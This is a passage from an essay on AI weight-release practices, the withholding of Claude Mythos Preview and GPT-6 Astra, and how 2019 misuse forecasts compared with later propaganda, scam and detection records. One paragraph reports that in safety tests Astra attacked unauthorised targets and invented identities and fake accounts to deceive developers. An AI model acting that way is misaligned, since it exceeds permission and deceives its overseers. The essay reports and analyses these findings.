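Sutskever also told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023) highlighted this admission, which deserves some weight because a company that wanted to look responsible would have put safety first. Both Mollman and Vincent raised another possible motive, that a list of training texts might help copyright holders to sue. Sutskever denied that this was why OpenAI kept the list private. He said that training data was a form of technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for the same reason as the parameter count.

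### The developers who published

In 2021, anyone who wanted a large open model had to wait for volunteers to build one. EleutherAI, the group Connor Leahy had co-founded, published GPT-Neo and GPT-J, along with their training data, within about a year of GPT-3's launch. GPT-J, the larger model, had six billion parameters, about as many as one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI had kept private. EleutherAI's software for testing models also let outsiders work out the sizes of the models behind OpenAI's API.

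In 2022, about two years after OpenAI, two groups trained models as large as the full GPT-3. *Open-source Language Models* (Huang, 2023) studied both. Meta trained OPT-175B to give researchers a model comparable to GPT-3, and published with it a 114-page logbook of hardware failures and false starts. BigScience, a project of over 1,200 researchers, most of them unpaid, trained the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM with about $5 million of computing time granted by the French government. They wanted a model that covered more than English and Chinese, so they trained it on 46 human languages.

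One of BLOOM's builders told Huang that the team had to try nearly everything because there was so little public information about training a model of that size. An organiser said that with so many volunteers, nobody felt responsible for the whole project. Huang concluded that the people with the strongest reasons to publish usually had the least computing power, so open models had consistently trailed closed ones. Meta was the main exception, and she thought its releases had a disproportionate effect.

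Meta offered the weights of its next model, LLaMA, to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week they had leaked to the public. In OpenAI's comparison a few weeks later, LLaMA scored 84.2 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, against 85.5 for GPT-3.5 and 95.3 for GPT-4. By that one measure, the public had a model nearly as good as GPT-3.5, the best OpenAI had sold until that month.

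Researchers then built Vicuna, a chatbot with 13 billion parameters, by fine-tuning LLaMA on users' conversations with ChatGPT. Fine-tuning took so little computation that a university group could adapt a large model it could never have trained itself. Huang estimated that Vicuna's fine-tuning took about 4 × 10^18 arithmetic operations, while training BLOOM had taken about 1.8 × 10^23, some 44,000 times as many.

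Chinese companies soon became the most important publishers of strong models. Alibaba had been releasing the weights of its Qwen models since 2023, and in January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek reported scores in mathematics and programming close to those of OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had first shown only four months earlier. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that Altman criticized OpenAI's secrecy while answering questions on Reddit less than two weeks after R1's release. Sutskever had called openness a mistake two years before. Altman added that not all his colleagues agreed with him and that changing the policy wasn't OpenAI's highest priority.

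In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. The two models had about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, and their licence allowed commercial use. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to make it as dangerous as it could in biology and computer hacking, and reported that the fine-tuned model still fell below the level OpenAI's rules treat as high-risk. OpenAI had done nothing comparable in 2019, when it left tests of fine-tuning on extremist writing to Middlebury.

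OpenAI resumed publishing weights with gpt-oss but withheld those of its best model, GPT-5, which it launched two days later. AI21 also turned to open weights. Contrary Research wrote in August 2025 that the company hoped they would win customers' trust, and described its Jurassic models as outdated. It listed OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini as still closed.

How far open weights trail closed ones depends on the measure. They were about two years behind GPT-3 in size and, by DeepSeek's account, four months behind o1 in solving problems. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model with exceptional skill at hacking. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, guessed that three to five organisations, all in the United States, could build something similar within a few months. If he was right, the gap in hacking was wider than the gap in early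 2025, since Chinese companies were the main publishers of strong open weights. But this was one commentator's guess, and Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic called the model Claude Mythos Preview and declined to sell it to the public. It had never let customers download a Claude model, so it was now withholding API access, which in 2020 had been the cautious alternative to publishing a model. It gave Mythos to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, to find and repair flaws in their software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations to check important programs. The Decoder reported that Anthropic meant to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before widely offering one as strong as Mythos.

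Journalists immediately thought of GPT-2, partly because some of the same people were involved. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been OpenAI's research director in 2019 and had insisted that the world needed time to prepare. Jack Clark had also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

The evidence was far better this time. In 2019 OpenAI had samples of prose, scores for predicting words and a list of things that might go wrong. Anthropic had specific results, which The Decoder summarised:

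- Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it.
- It found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that an automated testing tool had run five million times without noticing anything.
- In tests on known weaknesses in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks. Anthropic's previous model had managed two in several hundred attempts.

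Nearly all of this came from Anthropic, which had an interest in making its model sound powerful. But other programmers can examine and repair a flaw in OpenBSD, whereas nobody in February 2019 could check whether GPT-2 would change voters' minds. Outsiders had also noticed a change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said that AI-written reports of security flaws had been obviously wrong or poor until about a month earlier, when "the world switched". He was talking about AI tools in general, so his remark supports the claim that the danger was real but not any particular claim about Mythos.

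Romero wrote that OpenAI had held back GPT-2 because it didn't know what the model could do, while Anthropic held back Mythos because it knew what that model could do. Some people suspected both companies of advertising. Anthropic gave up more income by withholding Mythos than OpenAI had by withholding GPT-2, which wasn't for sale. But Anthropic still planned to charge its partners once they had used up $100 million of free credit.

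The delay also had a clearer purpose. Anthropic gave the model first to many of the people who can repair flaws in software, whereas nobody could repair the problem the Electronic Frontier Foundation saw in GPT-2.

OpenAI faced a similar decision in September 2026 and set different limits. In *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for computer attacks, the highest in its safety rules. It then began to offer a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, first to selected organisations and later to paying users of ChatGPT and the API. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. A company can give customers different levels of access in this way only while it keeps the weights.

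Refusals don't help when the model itself causes the trouble. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's filters switched off. Astra attacked software projects it had no permission to touch in 29.2 per cent of runs on simulated tasks, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, The Next Web reported. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) says Astra invented false identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Astra often appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation, but the institute's Robert Kirk noted that it also attacked targets it had described as real.

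The same week, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more inclined to exceed its instructions. In 2019 OpenAI had worried about what people would do with GPT-2, and now it also worried about what the model would do for them without being asked. Jackson approved of the decision but objected to a private company making it, since some users were already promising to move to Anthropic and competitors might not hold back their own models. Jess Whittlestone, a policy researcher in London, had said much the same about GPT-4 in 2023. Governments had still not provided the outside authority that Shevlane's theory requires.

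### Why the practice spread

Other companies may have closed their weights because OpenAI had. They may instead have been responding to the same costs, hopes of revenue and fears of misuse, or they may never have been very open. In Huang's view, OpenAI led the move away from openness, beginning it with GPT-2 and establishing it with GPT-3, and DeepMind followed.

DeepMind is a bad example of a company following OpenAI. It had kept AlphaGo and AlphaZero to itself years before GPT-3, and it offered no API for Gopher. The simplest explanation is that DeepMind kept Gopher closed out of habit.

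Habit explains less about Google's language researchers, who released T5 in full eight months after OpenAI withheld GPT-2. OpenAI's example hadn't changed their practice by then, but by 2022 they were withholding PaLM's weights. In between, GPT-3 had shown that one large model could do many jobs without fine-tuning and that businesses would pay for it. Google may have learned from OpenAI that such a model was valuable, but it didn't need OpenAI's example to keep valuable technology private.

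Companies' stated reasons are only moderately useful as evidence, since few would admit to imitation. AI21 and Cohere cited cost, and in 2023 OpenAI listed competition ahead of safety among its reasons. The safety reasons are also hard to separate from the commercial ones. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that basic safety research had made its models considerably more useful to customers.

It is more revealing to compare how close each developer was to OpenAI with how it paid for its work:

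| Developer | Connection with OpenAI | Source of money | What it did with its large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Followed its size limit in 2019 | Investors and customers | Sold access |
| Cohere | None known among its founders | Investors and customers | Sold access |
| Anthropic | Founders built GPT-3 | Investors and customers | Sold access |
| DeepMind | None | Google | Kept Gopher private |
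| Meta | Set out to match GPT-3 | Advertising | Gave weights to researchers |
| BigScience | Used the GPT-3 paper as a guide | Public grant | Published weights |
| EleutherAI | Leahy had consulted its staff in 2019 | Volunteers and donated computing | Published weights |

A lab's source of money predicts whether it released its weights better than its connection to OpenAI does. Cohere's founders came largely from Google, yet they chose the same arrangement as OpenAI. Leahy had held back his copy of GPT-2, yet he helped to found the group that did most to publish models like GPT-3. Anthropic fits either explanation, because its founders came from OpenAI and also needed customers. Later changes also fit the funding explanation better. AI21 opened its weights when its models were no longer among the strongest, and OpenAI published gpt-oss after DeepSeek had made comparable weights free.

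Money explains only some of the choices in the table. Google and Meta both earned most of their revenue from advertising, yet they made opposite choices. This may be partly because Google had a cloud business through which it could sell access to a model, and Meta didn't. Fear of misuse probably mattered too, and increasingly so. It is a better explanation than revenue for why Anthropic withheld Mythos even from paying customers.

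OpenAI's largest influence may have been on the market. If it had released GPT-3's weights in June 2020, AI21 could hardly have charged much for a model of about the same strength a year later. Companies would have had to build something clearly better before keeping it private was worthwhile. By closing GPT-3, OpenAI made it easier for others to earn money from similar models, and it gave them a working example of usage rules, application reviews and prices per unit of text. That probably made closed weights usual a year or two sooner. Training costs were already in the millions and rising, so companies would probably have stopped giving away their best models before long anyway.

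The staged release of GPT-2 seems to have mattered less. It gave a few laboratories a reason to withhold models for some months in 2019, and it made misuse a normal topic when releasing a model. But OpenAI had published the full GPT-2 before it sold access to any model, and the companies that opened APIs in 2021 had a commercial reason to keep their weights closed, regardless of what happened with GPT-2.

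## The forecasts of 2019 compared with the record to 2026

By 2026 the public had used models far stronger than GPT-2 for long enough to check the forecasts of 2019. In February 2019 OpenAI named four possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, and spam and phishing. In November it added that machine-written text would become harder to detect as models grew. Hugh Zhang expected society to become more sceptical, as it had with Photoshop.

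People have since used language models for all four misuses. There is much less evidence about how much harm the models added. Investigators can often establish that a propagandist used a model, but they can seldom find out how the propaganda affected its readers.

### How persuasive GPT-3's propaganda was

In December 2021, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues used GPT-3 to test whether such text could change what people believe (*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 2024). They started with six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert, probably state-aligned campaigns from Iran or Russia. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the article's main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. GPT-3 then wrote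 three new articles per topic.

The survey covered 8,221 Americans. Each person rated their agreement with the claims on four of the topics without reading anything, then read an article on each of the other two and rated the claims on those topics.

| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The real propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
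| GPT-3's articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from prompts in better English | 46.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each topic, from those prompts | 52.7% |

GPT-3 was therefore nearly as persuasive as the real propagandists, and equally persuasive after a little human editing. The last figure probably overstates its persuasiveness, because Goldstein and colleagues picked the article with the highest survey score out of three on each topic, and the highest score is partly luck. A propagandist would have to choose an article without knowing the scores.

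These effects are much larger than those Kreps and her co-authors found with GPT-2, whose stories did little to change people's views on foreign policy. But Goldstein and his colleagues asked about the specific claim people had just read, and belief in such a claim is easier to shift than an opinion about policy. They didn't test whether the belief lasted, and outside a survey most people would never have opened the article. Goldstein told Micah Hanks of The Debrief that nobody should assume a campaign is effective just because it uses AI.

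### A Russian-backed site adopts a language model

DC Weekly gave researchers a rare chance to see what real propagandists gain from a language model. The site posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation, which the BBC and Clemson University exposed in December 2023. Until 20 September of that year, its operators copied articles from other outlets, largely The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, and changed little except the name of the source. From then on, they used a language model to rewrite the articles. They sometimes forgot to delete the model's notes, including a note that the article favoured Republicans and Trump, in line with the instructions.

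In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues analysed the 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch. They used its busier months as the baseline, because output had dropped shortly before the switch and a comparison with that period would have exaggerated the increase. The site also covered a wider range of subjects, because the model could translate Russian state media and slant ordinary news reports as the operators wanted. Wack and colleagues couldn't rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time.

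They then took ten articles on the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it, and tested them on 880 Americans. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the author. The older articles were very slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily have been due to chance, and people found the site equally credible in both periods. So the operators could use the model to publish far more without measurable loss of quality. The respondents were not the site's actual readers, however, and nobody knows how many of those readers changed their minds.

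The operation's best-known success was a false story that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought several luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of Congress. Wack and colleagues think the rewritten articles served mainly to make the site look like a working newspaper to visitors who came for a story like this one. OpenAI had not thought of that use in 2019.

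One leaked note named OpenAI's GPT-3 as the author. A model's output can misidentify the model that produced it, but if the note was accurate, the operators were using a model whose weights OpenAI had never published. In that case, OpenAI's API monitoring failed to stop a state-backed operation for about ten weeks.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026

Both companies publish reports on customers they have caught and banned, and rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories and measures how far an operation's material spreads. Material from a Category Two operation hardly gets beyond the operators' own sites and accounts. OpenAI put one operation in Category Five because politicians in several countries had apparently commented on its material.

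Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. According to Shivam's *AI scaling fake newsrooms, surveillance, and online dating scams*, the biggest fake newsroom in that report belonged to a French advertising agency that sold influence campaigns. The agency used Claude to fill about 70 invented local news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and could have the same story rewritten for readers with different political views. Most of the articles got little response from real people.

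In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more campaigns. The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and pitched their articles to real publications, and about a dozen publications ran nearly 100 of the articles. The Russian campaign set up a research centre in Latin America and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was these employees' own research.

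OpenAI had reported a third case in August, a fake Israeli think tank run from Russia. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* says the site's operators used ChatGPT to promote it but not to write its articles. Of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled, the operators had copied 34 from real academics.

| Operation | Main material | Category |
|---|---|---|
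| French agency's news sites | 8,913 or more articles by Claude | Two |
| Iranian comments on social media | Mass comments | Two |
| Fake Israeli think tank | Copied papers, posts written with ChatGPT | Low Three |
| Iranian fake journalists | Nearly 100 articles edited with ChatGPT | Four |
| Russian research centre in Latin America | Staff research, forged documents and recordings | Five |

Of the five cases that companies chose to publish, the operation that spread furthest had hired people, while the one that had a model write the most spread least. Five selected cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that the cost of writing, which most of the argument in 2019 was about, was not propagandists' main obstacle. They still had to get somebody to publish the text or pay attention to it.

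Even the Category Five rating needs careful interpretation. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, following NBC News, reported that the Russian group had circulated a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the Bolivian government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz. The recording had a real effect, since the government had to deny the claim, but it was synthetic audio, which GPT-2 couldn't produce. The operators also exaggerated. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, they asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them.

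Eric Zelikman had worried most about fake grass-roots comments, and these have appeared too. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes probably Chinese accounts that wrote comments blaming data centres for Americans' electricity bills. CNA's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to help create fake Facebook personas, avoid detection* reports that OpenAI saw little or no genuine engagement with this campaign or a second one about tariffs. But counting replies isn't a very good test of Zelikman's fear, because people who only glance at a comment don't reply to it.

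Criminals use the models as well. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that were livelier and sounded less foreign than the usual ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group that wanted help with phishing, and a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that hoped to work faster and with fewer mistakes. OpenAI forecast this correctly, but scammers made money before they had language models. Measuring what the models added would require comparing scammers' takings with and without them.

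These reports cover only misuse that a company noticed on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says operators may use different companies' models at different stages of their work, so each provider may see only part of an operation. Someone running an open-weights model on their own computer doesn't appear in any provider's records. Anthropic also says it selects notable cases, not typical ones, so its cases don't show how common misuse is.

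Within those limits, the reports agree that operators kept adding AI to methods they already used. Tom's Hardware describes this pattern in the more than 40 networks OpenAI had disrupted since 2024. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* attributes the same view to OpenAI's October report: the models made the work quicker and the language more fluent, but the methods largely resembled those from before generative AI.

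### Detection after the GPT-2 detector

In January 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI released a free classifier meant to recognise text from any language model. In OpenAI's own tests, it caught 26 per cent of machine-written English texts and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of those written by people. OpenAI withdrew the classifier that July because of its low accuracy.

Those rates would have made it useless for moderation. On a site with 10,000 posts, of which 100 were synthetic, it would have flagged 26 synthetic posts and 891 human ones, so less than 3 per cent of the posts it flagged would have been synthetic. For the 95 per cent detector of 2019, the share on the same site would have been 16 per cent.

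The drop in accuracy fits OpenAI's forecast that detection would get harder, but the two detectors had different tasks. The 2019 detector had to recognise text from one model, and OpenAI had trained it on plenty of that model's text, whereas the 2023 classifier had to recognise text from many models. Some of the drop must come from the harder task rather than the size of the models.

While DC Weekly copied articles word for word, anyone could find the original by pasting a sentence into a search engine. After the site switched to a language model, these searches returned nothing.

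Investigators nevertheless kept exposing operations, mostly with evidence other than the style of the text. DC Weekly published articles that contained notes from its model. A social network's settings showed that the accounts of one of the supposed Western journalists were based in Iran. The fake Israeli think tank called Germany's traffic-light coalition "the Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for traffic light, in an article that no OpenAI model had written. OpenAI could also read the progress reports that operators drafted in ChatGPT, which only a company that hosts the model can do.

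Solaiman and her co-authors expected in 2019 that platforms would need to look at accounts and connections as well as text. Goldstein and colleagues gave the same advice in 2024, because a fake account is fake whether a person or a model writes its posts. Detecting synthetic text from the text alone seems to have become about as hard as OpenAI feared, but this mattered less than it might have because investigators had other clues.

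### Whether the public learned scepticism

Zhang predicted that people would learn what machines can write and that this knowledge would protect them. The first part has largely come true. Wack and colleagues cite a survey in which most respondents around the world worried that AI could spread disinformation.

The second part looks weaker. Only 38.7 per cent of the people who read the real propaganda in Goldstein's experiment found it trustworthy, and GPT-3's articles did at least as well. Yet agreement with the propagandists' claims nearly doubled. This shows that a largely distrustful audience can still shift a long way, though the increase may have come mainly from the minority who trusted what they read, so distrust may still offer some protection.

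Goldstein and colleagues ran their survey before ChatGPT existed, and Wack and colleagues ran theirs more than a year after its launch. Both the copied and the rewritten articles in the later survey still persuaded American readers, even though machine-written text was well known by then. The surveys used different articles and questions, so they can't show whether readers had become somewhat harder to persuade in between.

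The results of an experiment on tweets are more favourable to Zhang. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes a study by Spitale and co-authors in which 697 people in five English-speaking countries judged whether tweets were true and whether a person or GPT-3 had written them. They couldn't tell who had written the tweets, but they were good at recognising false ones, averaging 0.92 out of 1 when a person had written them and 0.89 when GPT-3 had. The difference was small but statistically significant. Readers may not need to know that a machine wrote a text if they can judge whether its claims are true, though that is easier with a familiar subject than with one like Syria's oil fields.

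### Jack Clark's verdict in 2024

In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024), by then at Anthropic, looked back on the announcement he had helped write five years earlier. He wrote that everything on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with far better systems released much later, and that the effects had so far been less serious than he expected. He thought the most disruptive use, which OpenAI hadn't listed, was filling the web with low-grade text to make money, without any particular wish to deceive.

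Clark thought he and his colleagues had gone wrong by asking "what would an evil OpenAI do with this technology". Most spammers, like most organisations, lack OpenAI's skill and money. Misuse grew once anyone could type a request into a simple page such as ChatGPT. This supports the warning by Solaiman and her co-authors about easy-to-use public services, and it is awkward for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main products are these simple interfaces.

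He also thought OpenAI should have done more experiments to back up each misuse on its list, much as the Electronic Frontier Foundation had argued at the time.

Clark suspected that OpenAI had even encouraged others to build and publish such models, because people wanted to prove it wrong. He named CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and Grover as examples. His explanation is plausible for OpenGPT-2, whose makers set out to show that GPT-2 was easy to replicate, but it fits Grover less well, since Grover's developers partly followed OpenAI's example. If OpenAI had published GPT-2 in February, there would have been fewer copies mainly because everyone could have downloaded the original.

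His strongest argument was about cost. He took a public estimate that training GPT-2 cost $50,000 in 2019, and estimated that it would cost about $250 in 2024, or 200 times less. The $250 is about 12 times the $20 that Willison gave for the smallest version, and the full GPT-2 has about 12 times as many parameters. If he just scaled up the smallest version's price by size, as Howard had in 2019, $250 is probably too low, because larger models usually need more training text as well. But even if training cost several thousand dollars, no developer could have kept a model that capable scarce for long.

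Clark concluded that people who correctly foresee a danger are still bad at judging when it will arrive and how severe it will be, and shouldn't base strict rules on such guesses. He had become more wary of giving governments power because they rarely give it back, writing that "policy is a ratchet". He had doubts about licences for developing AI, rules that make large open models harder to release, and a worldwide pause. Anthropic would have had to comply with such rules, so he wasn't a disinterested judge. He still supported the GPT-2 announcement's proposal that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

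### The charge of a false alarm

A harsher reading is that GPT-2 was never dangerous, and that OpenAI made later warnings easier to dismiss. Zhang made the first claim in The Gradient at the time, and he has turned out to be closer to right about GPT-2 than OpenAI was. Clark recalled that some critics had seen the affair as "weird marketing for a trinket", and he asked whether people warning about GPT-4 and Claude 3 in 2024 were making the same mistake.

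OpenAI could answer that a precaution against an unlikely disaster usually turns out to have been unnecessary. If it had put the chance of serious misuse at 5 per cent, for example, it would have expected several years to pass without any. But it gave no probability, so nobody can say how wrong it was.

The second half of the charge is harder to support. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos met with suspicion, which suggests that the GPT-2 episode had made such warnings somewhat less credible. But around 50 organisations still agreed to use Mythos to look for flaws in software, so the weak warning in 2019 had not stopped them from acting on a better-supported one.

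### Whether the delay prevented any harm

Anyone could download the full GPT-2 from 5 November 2019, and no serious harm from it came to light. The nine-month delay therefore probably prevented nothing, but the evidence can't prove this. Nobody monitors what people do with downloaded weights, so a modest amount of spam or a few hundred fake reviews could easily have gone unnoticed. Anyone who wanted a better tool could apply for GPT-3 seven months later, which left GPT-2 little time to attract serious misuse.

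Conditions after the full release also differed from those OpenAI had worried about. By November 2019, platforms had OpenAI's detector and a large collection of samples, and the public had read nine months of warnings. The fact that there was little apparent misuse in 2020 could mean either that GPT-2 was harmless or that these preparations worked. It is more likely that GPT-2 was harmless, because the detector wasn't accurate enough to stop a campaign and GPT-2 wrote sensible text only about half the time.
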